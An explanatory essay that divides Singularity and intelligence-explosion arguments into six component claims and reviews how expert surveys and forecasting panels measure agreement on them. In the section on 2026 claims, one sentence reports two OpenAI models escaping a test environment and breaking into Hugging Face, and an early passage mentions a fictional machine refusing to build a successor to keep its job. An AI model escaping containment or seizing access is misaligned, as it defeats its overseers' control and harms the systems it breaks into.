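# How far experts agree on the separate claims behind the Singularity and the intelligence explosion

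## What the arguments say

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI, so that years of advances fit into months or less. The technological singularity (often just "the Singularity") is a broader, looser term for a break in history that accelerating technology or superhuman intelligence would cause. Both are predictions that a few mathematicians and statisticians put forward in the 1950s and 1960s, and AI companies now plan around something like them. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more and more of the work of designing its successor, and both hope and fear that this will radically speed up progress.

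An intelligence explosion would be one cause of a singularity, but a singularity could also have others, such as rapid growth in many technologies at once.

### I. J. Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In a report on early artificial neural networks, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The version that later writers quote came six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself takes up a single sentence after that definition. Written out in full, it goes like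 this:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer can design a better machine.
5. The better machine is a better designer again, and it designs a machine that is better still.
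6. As this repeats, machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind. This is the "intelligence explosion".

Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit: a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, for AI that rewrites its own files as well as AI that builds a new system from scratch, and even for cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon run out. Good had seen that there is little difference between a machine repairing itself and building its successor. In one science-fiction story, a machine refused to design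 a better machine because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

This argument has some gaps. The difficulty of designing each new machine might grow faster than the designer's skill, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't rule that out. The steps also don't specify how long each machine takes to build or how large each improvement is. Machines that arrived a century apart would fit everything up to the word "explosion". Good did have speed in mind. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained "explosive" as far faster than anything that has ever occurred in any science. But that speed is an extra claim, which doesn't follow from the premise that better designers can build better machines.

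The argument also assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists, so Good needed a separate argument for how people would build one. In the 1962 essay, he thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In 1965, he thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains is easier.

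Both estimates rest on the assumption that human intelligence is not a natural limit. Good considered the possibility that a brain above a certain size has problems of organisation that cannot be overcome, but he preferred more ordinary explanations for why people are not cleverer. One was that a larger head would make them top-heavy, a constraint that does not apply to machines.

### Von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil

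The word "singularity" has a different origin. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of a close friend, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they always had. Ulam's one-sentence summary of the conversation, which later writers often print as von Neumann's own words, does not mention thinking machines.

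Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treated the creation of minds greater than human as the essence of the Singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He took von Neumann to have meant ordinary progress. Vinge expected such minds to speed up progress, including progress in making still greater minds, until existing ways of predicting the future stopped working. He described four routes to them, which were AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

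The inventor Ray Kurzweil attributes the Singularity mainly to exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each period. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their machines rather than be left behind by them, as in Good's account. He also expected growth to stay finite and only look vertical to people without enhancements. The book dates the Singularity to around 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts traces that date largely to hardware trends and a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil gives the same year.

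In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term, so a person who says "I believe in the Singularity" has not said very much about what they believe.

### How people make and improve an AI model

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to learn from its teachers rather like a child, through reward and correction. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, but they don't use the miniature radio transmitters that Good suggested for connecting the parts.

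A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. To train a language model, a computer takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, where a person or another program can score the results, and use the scores to guide further adjustments.

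Running a model means using it after training. A company can run as many copies of a model at once as its chips allow. This is important to the argument because a human expert takes decades to raise and educate, while another copy of a trained model needs only an available chip.

Better models come from three ingredients. Data is what developers train the model on. Algorithms are the methods, including the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the way of scoring tasks. Compute is the computing power for training models, running them and testing research ideas. The ingredients can partly replace one another. For example, a better algorithm can give the same ability with less compute.

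Much of the research at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models, consists of looking for such improvements. A researcher has an idea, such as a better rule for adjusting the parameters, writes the code, and tests it on a small model. Many ideas fail at this point. The ideas that work go into a large training run, which can occupy many chips for weeks or months. Other staff collect and clean data, write new tasks, and test the finished model.

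Automating AI research means having AI take over the parts that people do at a keyboard, all of which it could do in principle. Some of this has begun. Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the arithmetic that takes up most of a model's running time), helped write the code of new AI systems, and ran experiments to improve AI systems step by step. Other parts of the process are not keyboard work. Training runs take time to finish, and chips have to be manufactured even if AI designs them.

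The loop that Good described now has a concrete form. Ord sets out a simple formula, common in recent models, for the amount of research labour that AI can supply:

*AI labour = compute × efficiency*

Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and the copies find an algorithm that lets each one run on half the compute. The lab can now run 20,000 copies without buying more chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. An intelligence explosion set off in this way, by better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly constant, would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

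Ord points out that this formula describes more labour, not smarter labour, so "labour explosion" would be a better name for what it models. Good meant machines that get more intelligent, which is harder to put into an equation because there is no settled way to measure intelligence. Ord treats the labour version as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

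### What "agreement" can mean

Whether experts agree with Good depends on the claim, because Good was more confident of some than of others. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. In the 1962 essay, Good had guessed that the year would be 1978, and had bet that machine intelligence has no ceiling while granting that it might. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which refutes the 1978 guess and counts against Good's sense of timing, but does not test the claim that such a machine would lead to an explosion.

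Experts can therefore agree on whether a claim is possible, how probable it is, or when it will come true. Calling a claim possible means only that nothing known rules it out. A researcher can think an intelligence explosion is possible and give it a 2% chance, and that 2% is the researcher's credence in the claim. People who agree on the probability can still disagree on the date. Two people can both be 90% sure that AI will one day outdo humans at all intellectual work, while one expects it in five years and the other in 150.

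Writers on the Singularity do not always separate the claim that it can happen from the claim that it will. Vinge allowed that it might never happen, perhaps because single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case hardware would fall short and stop improving. But Vinge also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition between countries and companies makes every advance in automation too tempting to forbid. A reader can accept that the Singularity is possible and still doubt that competition makes it inevitable.

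Questions about dates can also obscure how likely respondents think an event is. If a survey asks for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened, someone who gives it a 40% chance of ever happening cannot name one. If the survey instead asks when the event will happen, assuming that it does, the answers don't show whether respondents expect it at all.

Summarizing many people's answers in one figure creates a further problem. That figure is usually the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of answers is even. In an invented example, each person in two groups of ten gives a credence in the same claim.

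| | Answers | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | three say 45%, four say 50%, three say 55% | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| Group B | five say 5%, five say 95% | 50% | 5% to 95% |

The two groups have the same median and the same average, 50%. The people in group A agree that the claim could go either way. In group B, half are almost sure the claim is false and half are almost sure it is true, so 50% is no one's opinion. Telling the groups apart requires a measure of spread, such as the range of the middle half of answers.

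One person can also change the median of a divided group sharply. If one sceptic in group B switches from 5% to 95%, the median jumps from 50% to 95%. In group A, no single change of mind can move the median. If one person goes from 45% to 95%, for example, it stays at 50%.

The same applies to dates, except that some people answer "never". A median can include that answer by ranking it after the latest year, but an average of years cannot. But a median of 2060 could still come from a group that expects the event around 2060, or from one whose members mostly say either 2030 or "never".

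## How the arguments divide into separate claims

When some people expect the Singularity by 2030 and others say it will never happen, they may have different events in mind. One person may mean a runaway process inside an AI company, and another a future that nobody can predict. Several writers have therefore divided the arguments into separate claims, so that people can say which ones they reject.

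### Schools and meanings

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, divided discussion of the Singularity into three schools. Each has a fairly modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive |
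| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | Only a mind at least as smart could predict a superhuman one, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

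The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware's capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it predicts what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim because minds running at transistor speed should improve hardware faster than Moore's law predicts.

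Agreeing with all three core claims commits a person to very little. For example, the feedback loop in the intelligence-explosion school does not have to produce an explosion. If each improvement triggers 0.9 further improvements on average, a single improvement leads to about ten in total and the chain dies out. If it triggers 1.1, the improvements grow into an explosion, with about 117 in the fiftieth round alone.

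Sandberg collected a broader set of nine meanings. Six describe a pattern of growth: accelerating technological change, technology that helps to build better technology, an intelligence explosion, rising complexity that ends in a crisis, an inflexion point at which growth begins to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. The other three describe a result: superintelligence, a new form of organisation (such as artificial minds succeeding humanity), or a horizon beyond which people cannot predict. Someone using the inflexion-point meaning could say that the Singularity has already passed, since D. J. LePoire's fit to the history of physics puts the midpoint of that science's progress at 1925.

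Sandberg noted that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He gave one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the final state of a collapsing universe. Sixteen years later, Ord was unsure whether anyone in the field believes that AI's abilities will actually become infinite. Some models contain a mathematical singularity, a date at which the curve goes vertical, but the people who use them generally expect actual progress to stop following the curve before then. The objection that nothing can grow without limit therefore refutes a view that hardly anyone holds.

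Some of the remaining meanings are related as cause and effect. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and a singularity as the end state. This sequence fits Good's argument but not Kurzweil's.

### From definitions to premises

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, identified three features that careful accounts of the Singularity share. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, whether it lasts hours or decades. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond human ones that measures such as IQ tests lose their meaning.

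Someone can accept some of these claims without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson ranks galaxies, living things and aeroplanes on one scale, by how fast energy flows through a given mass of each. Superintelligence would be the next step on that scale, and Chaisson sees no reason to think it more important than earlier steps. Someone with this view could say in a survey that superintelligence is coming but that it will not cause a break in history.

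Eden's formula does not specify what accelerates. Candidates in the literature include intelligence, computations per dollar and economic output, so two people can both accept "acceleration" and still disagree about AI. The formula also covers both artificial minds and people who enhance their own minds with technology. Eden considers these scenarios almost opposite, since writers usually present artificial minds as a threat and enhancement as a triumph.

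The philosopher David Chalmers instead turned Good's argument into premises that a critic can deny one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
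2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows for a slow singularity.

Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a machine's lack of interest in building a successor. Chalmers did not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater. Doing so would have reduced the conclusion to "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it". If AI+ lacked the ability to design anything better, for example, that would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

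The move from AI to AI+ works if people build the first human-level system with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Human reproduction creates human-level minds but is not obviously extendible. Copying a brain in software is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably is extendible. The move to AI++ relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

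Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which premise was wrong, but this only partly worked. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, only three of whom had engaged with the premises in detail. About four commentators thought a singularity likely, and another eleven or so leaned that way or were sympathetic. They were all contributors to a symposium on the subject, so their views are weak evidence of what philosophers in general think.

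David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defines a more dramatic hypothesis than Chalmers's premises require. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) starts from an earlier version of Eden's formula, which has three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in it, and a discontinuity in human history. In Thorstad's version, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. Its growth accelerates for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's fate.

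"Accelerating" here could refer to absolute or relative growth. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals accelerates in absolute terms, because a rise from 2 to 4 is larger than a rise from 1 to 2, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Such growth can also be slow. At 2% a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad points out that most advocates mean something faster. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in less than 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

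The word "sustained" matters too, because growth can look explosive for decades and then flatten. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past growth but implied an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and objects only to the assumptions about growth. A person can accept these objections and still expect machines to do all the intellectual work that people do.

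Claims about AI's abilities are also separate from claims about its effects on the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, trace disagreements about dates to three questions: whether present methods can produce AI that does most economically valuable work, how quickly its abilities would then improve, and how quickly those abilities would transform the economy. Abilities could rise sharply inside a company while the economy barely changed, for example because regulators, customers and factories took years to adapt.

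### The six component claims

Together, these decompositions give six component claims, the separate statements that must hold for a full argument from today's AI to a break in history:

1. AI can match people at all intellectual work.
2. AI can take over AI research.
3. Each improvement speeds up the next, because better AI adds more research ability than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes away.
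4. Computing power, data and time will not stop the process.
5. The change will be fast, with AI going from roughly human level to far beyond it in years, months or less.
6. AI will far surpass people and change history.

Some of these claims are easy to confuse. AI could take over AI research without matching people at everything else. Chalmers notes that, in principle, a system well below human level overall could start the loop, as long as it could improve itself.

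Whether ideas get harder to find is also separate from whether bottlenecks stop the process. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one condition for an explosion is that self-improvement outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Some sceptics instead argue that researchers eventually have to test ideas in experiments that use a lot of compute, so a lab with a million brilliant AI researchers and too few chips would still have to wait.

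Progress can accelerate and still be slow. If the first improvement takes 100 years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first ten take about 650 years.

The table shows only the claims each argument depends on, and the writers often believed more. Vinge, for instance, expected superhuman minds to speed up progress, but the future could become unpredictable even if they didn't speed it up.

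| Component claim | Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Event horizon (Vinge) | Intelligence explosion (Good) | Premises of Chalmers | Hypothesis that Thorstad defines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can match people at all intellectual work | No | No, enhanced people would do | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the way to far greater intelligence |
| AI can take over AI research | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each improvement speeds up the next | Yes, for technology as a whole | No | Yes | Weaker form: the gains must not dwindle | Yes |
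| Computing power, data and time will not stop the process | Yes, for technology as a whole | Only up to the first superhuman mind | Yes | Partly: resource shortages count as defeaters | Yes, over a long stretch of growth |
| The change will be fast | Yes | No | Yes | Decades are enough | Yes |
| AI will far surpass people and change history | History changes as people merge with machines | History changes once minds pass human level | AI leaves people far behind | AI far surpasses people | Both parts |

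No row has a plain "yes" in every column. Good's argument, for example, would fail if AI turned out to be useless at AI research, but Vinge's would not, because people could still build the first superhuman mind themselves or enhance their own minds.

### Overtaking without acceleration

Machine intelligence could surpass human intelligence without its growth ever speeding up. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. For example, if people are at 100 and machines start at 20 and gain 4 points a year, machines match people after 20 years and reach 140 after 30.

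This may still look like a sudden leap to people, because they notice small differences in intelligence near their own level but hardly notice them far below it. Machines would seem to improve little for years and then pass quickly through the human range. A feeling that AI has suddenly taken off is therefore weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

In a linear takeover, the claim that AI can match people would be true, but the claim that each improvement speeds up the next would be false. Sandberg counts this as a singularity because superintelligence emerges. Thorstad's definition excludes linear growth, and Chalmers does not consider greater-than-human intelligence alone a full singularity. A linear takeover is not an intelligence explosion, because AI need not help improve AI.

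The consequences could still be drastic. Sandberg puts an economic model by Robin Hanson in the same category. In Hanson's model, the price of machine intelligence falls below human wages, and manufacturers can produce as much of it as the market demands. The economy then doubles in months rather than years, and the transition could take only a few years. Hanson did not assume that the faster economy also speeds up technological progress.

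### Self-improvement that settles into a steady pace

AI could also improve itself without accelerating for long. Ord's broad sense of recursive self-improvement includes loops that only multiply the speed of progress by a fixed factor. Much depends on how long it takes to go around the loop once, which Ord calls the generation time.

Suppose each trip around the loop makes AI 10% better. If people do the research and a trip takes a year, AI improves by 10% a year. If AI takes over and cuts the trip to a month, AI becomes about three times as good each year. But training and testing take some minimum time, so if a trip can't be shorter than a month, growth stays at that rate. If each trip added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would be linear.

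Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and finds it quite plausible that each generation would then improve on the last by a fixed percentage. In that case, progress would speed up while AI was taking over the research, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off. This would still be an intelligence explosion, because AI would cause a year's worth of advances to fit into a month. But the percentage rate would rise only during the handover, when each improvement sped up the next. So a researcher can deny that self-improvement keeps accelerating and still expect an abrupt change.

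Whether AI then far surpasses people depends on where growth levels off. Ord warns against assuming it would continue to the limits of intelligence itself. It could stop earlier, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because some fields lack training data.

### Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a podcast released in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that this was the moment he and others used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to Zahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in the "foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic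 preferred the phrase "the AI exponential".

But no company had achieved full recursive self-improvement when Axios reviewed these statements in August. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. If being "in the singularity" requires AI to improve itself repeatedly with minimal human guidance, Altman and Musk were wrong.

Altman probably meant something weaker. In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he had described a gradual transformation, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was explicitly not yet talking about fully automated self-improvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this with Kurzweil's unmistakable break and notes that under Altman's version, each new ability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. That makes his statement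 hard to refute. The statement is consistent with AI having started to take over AI research, but it does not imply further acceleration, an absence of bottlenecks or a particular speed.

The critics applied different tests. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, require that a system improve itself repeatedly and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence, and they find that current AI meets neither condition. They note that a model's parameters stay fixed after training, so a smarter model needs a new training run, which people start. The human role is a good reason to call the self-improvement loop incomplete. The fixed parameters matter less, because Good's and Ord's accounts both include a machine that designs its successor.

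Riemer and Peter also argue that it makes no sense to ask whether people or machines are more intelligent, because the two can't be ranked on a single scale. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI as a whole has overtaken people. But Chalmers had already restated the argument for an intelligence explosion without relying on general intelligence. His version needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps to build systems with more of that ability, and a link between it and other abilities that people care about.

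Shortly after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. None of the six component claims requires this. Good hoped for a docile ultraintelligent machine, and a docile machine could still design a better one.

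In *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, The Week's round-up of opinion, the commentator Szczerba accepted that a gentler singularity may be under way but saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

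## Who has been asked, and how far their answers can be trusted

The main studies of expert opinion cover only some of the six component claims. Thousands of respondents have said when they expect AI to match people at all tasks. Fewer have said whether they think an intelligence explosion would follow, and chips and data have mostly come up in small sets of interviews. The answers come from large surveys of AI researchers, a standing panel of forecasters, interviews with a few dozen people, and one joint paper with 22 authors.

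### Surveys of AI researchers

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts about the future of AI in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in 2016. Sarma and colleagues still list their survey among the major ones, but the experts answered about ten years before ChatGPT came out, so it is useful today mainly as a record of what experts expected before language models worked well.

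AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The team looked up email addresses for people who had published at leading AI conferences in the previous year and wrote to them individually. In 2022 it invited a random half of the authors at two conferences, and 738 people (17%) replied. In 2023 it invited all the authors it could reach from those two conferences and four other venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Authors from the four new venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider invitation probably doesn't explain why the answers changed between rounds.

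Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task, every job, and the job of an AI researcher in particular. Some also judged an argument close to Good's, that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The argument is conditional, so a respondent could call it sound and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research and development.

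The dates that people quote from these surveys come from an averaged curve, not from the median of individual answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages all the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2050, although two of the three think human-level AI probably won't have arrived by then. The team also has to turn "never" into a number, and in 2023 it used 100 million years. Another analyst could get a different date from the same answers, because both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

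The newest round, the best large survey of AI researchers, shows what they thought two years ago. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

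A more recent survey is much weaker. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. About a quarter said that recursive self-improvement already exists, which Cybernews had defined as a loop that can continue with little human intervention. No company had achieved this by August, so some respondents probably had a looser definition in mind.

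### Two dates for the same event

In 2023, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the combined answers of 1,714 respondents, the probability reached 50% in 2047. It also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and in the combined answers of 774 respondents, the probability reached 50% in 2116. Other rounds of the survey found a similar gap between the two dates.

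| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This makes little sense if respondents took the questions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

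Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before respondents estimated a date for the automation of all occupations, they had to estimate one for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may well lead people to give later dates than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

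The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents received a set of years and gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each one, while the other half received a set of probabilities and gave a year for each. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away, although both had the same definition of HLMI. The 2047 forecast combines the two groups' answers.

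A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as a warning, found a more extreme case. College graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was put. They gave much lower estimates when they saw the odds of some unlikely events as examples. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, which may make them somewhat less susceptible to this effect.

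The surveys are still useful for tracking how opinions change. In 2023 and again in 2024, respondents gave earlier dates for both tasks and occupations, though the questions barely changed. That shift is better evidence than any single date. Quoting only 2042 as the year researchers expect human-level AI leaves out the other estimate, 2098.

### Bias in who replies

When most people ignore a survey invitation, those who respond may have unusual opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the 2023 results were biased towards alarm. They pointed to the framing of the questions and the survey's funding. AI Impacts received some of its money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy that promote effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common.

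Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered every participant $50 so that people without strong feelings would have a reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit partway through in annoyance. Grace also thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if the aim were to please a funder who wanted bias. A 15% response rate is fairly normal for an invitation list this long, and a similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%.

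Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were already worried, and their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the headline risk figure, but it doesn't show when the 85% of invited people who didn't respond would expect human-level AI.

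The people who did not reply may have made the forecast dates too late. The team looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, and respondents who had taken their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. The 2024 round probably also has too few people from frontier labs, who see the most capable models first, because, as Portfolio notes, these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names.

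### A panel that makes checkable forecasts

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence. One way around this is to ask about events whose outcomes will be known within a few years, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

The panel's experts are a more varied group than AI Impacts' respondents. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between August and September 2025. Only 63 were computer scientists, while 57 came from industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The institute put the same questions to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

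The institute misdescribed one result in its report on the panel. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous years, as the blogger titotal explained on the Effective Altruism Forum.

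The share of the panel expected to call progress rapid can differ from the probability that progress is rapid. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expects 10% to call progress rapid even if it isn't. The correct answer to the institute's question is then 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), not 20%. Many respondents may have missed the difference, because the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

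The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the question. A forecast of "rapid progress" is hard to score unless someone decides in 2030 whether it happened, and the panel's vote will settle that. Asking experts to predict the vote is a reasonable way to test forecasters, but it doesn't reveal how likely they think rapid progress is. titotal suggested asking each expert for that probability as well. Until the institute does so, the 23% should not count as the experts' own probability of rapid progress.

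Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios was ambitious. In it, some homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher by the end of 2030. A panellist who expected less than this had no slower scenario to choose, and reading three ambitious scenarios may have changed what panellists considered ordinary progress.

The experts' forecasts of coding ability showed no sign that the scenarios had pushed them towards optimism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had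 scored 33% on a recent set of the problems, about five years early.

As a reader commented, the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, so the sample is smaller than it sounds. But the institute had found the same pattern before, when both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. People who misjudge test scores could still be right about slower changes, such as how quickly companies reorganise their research around AI.

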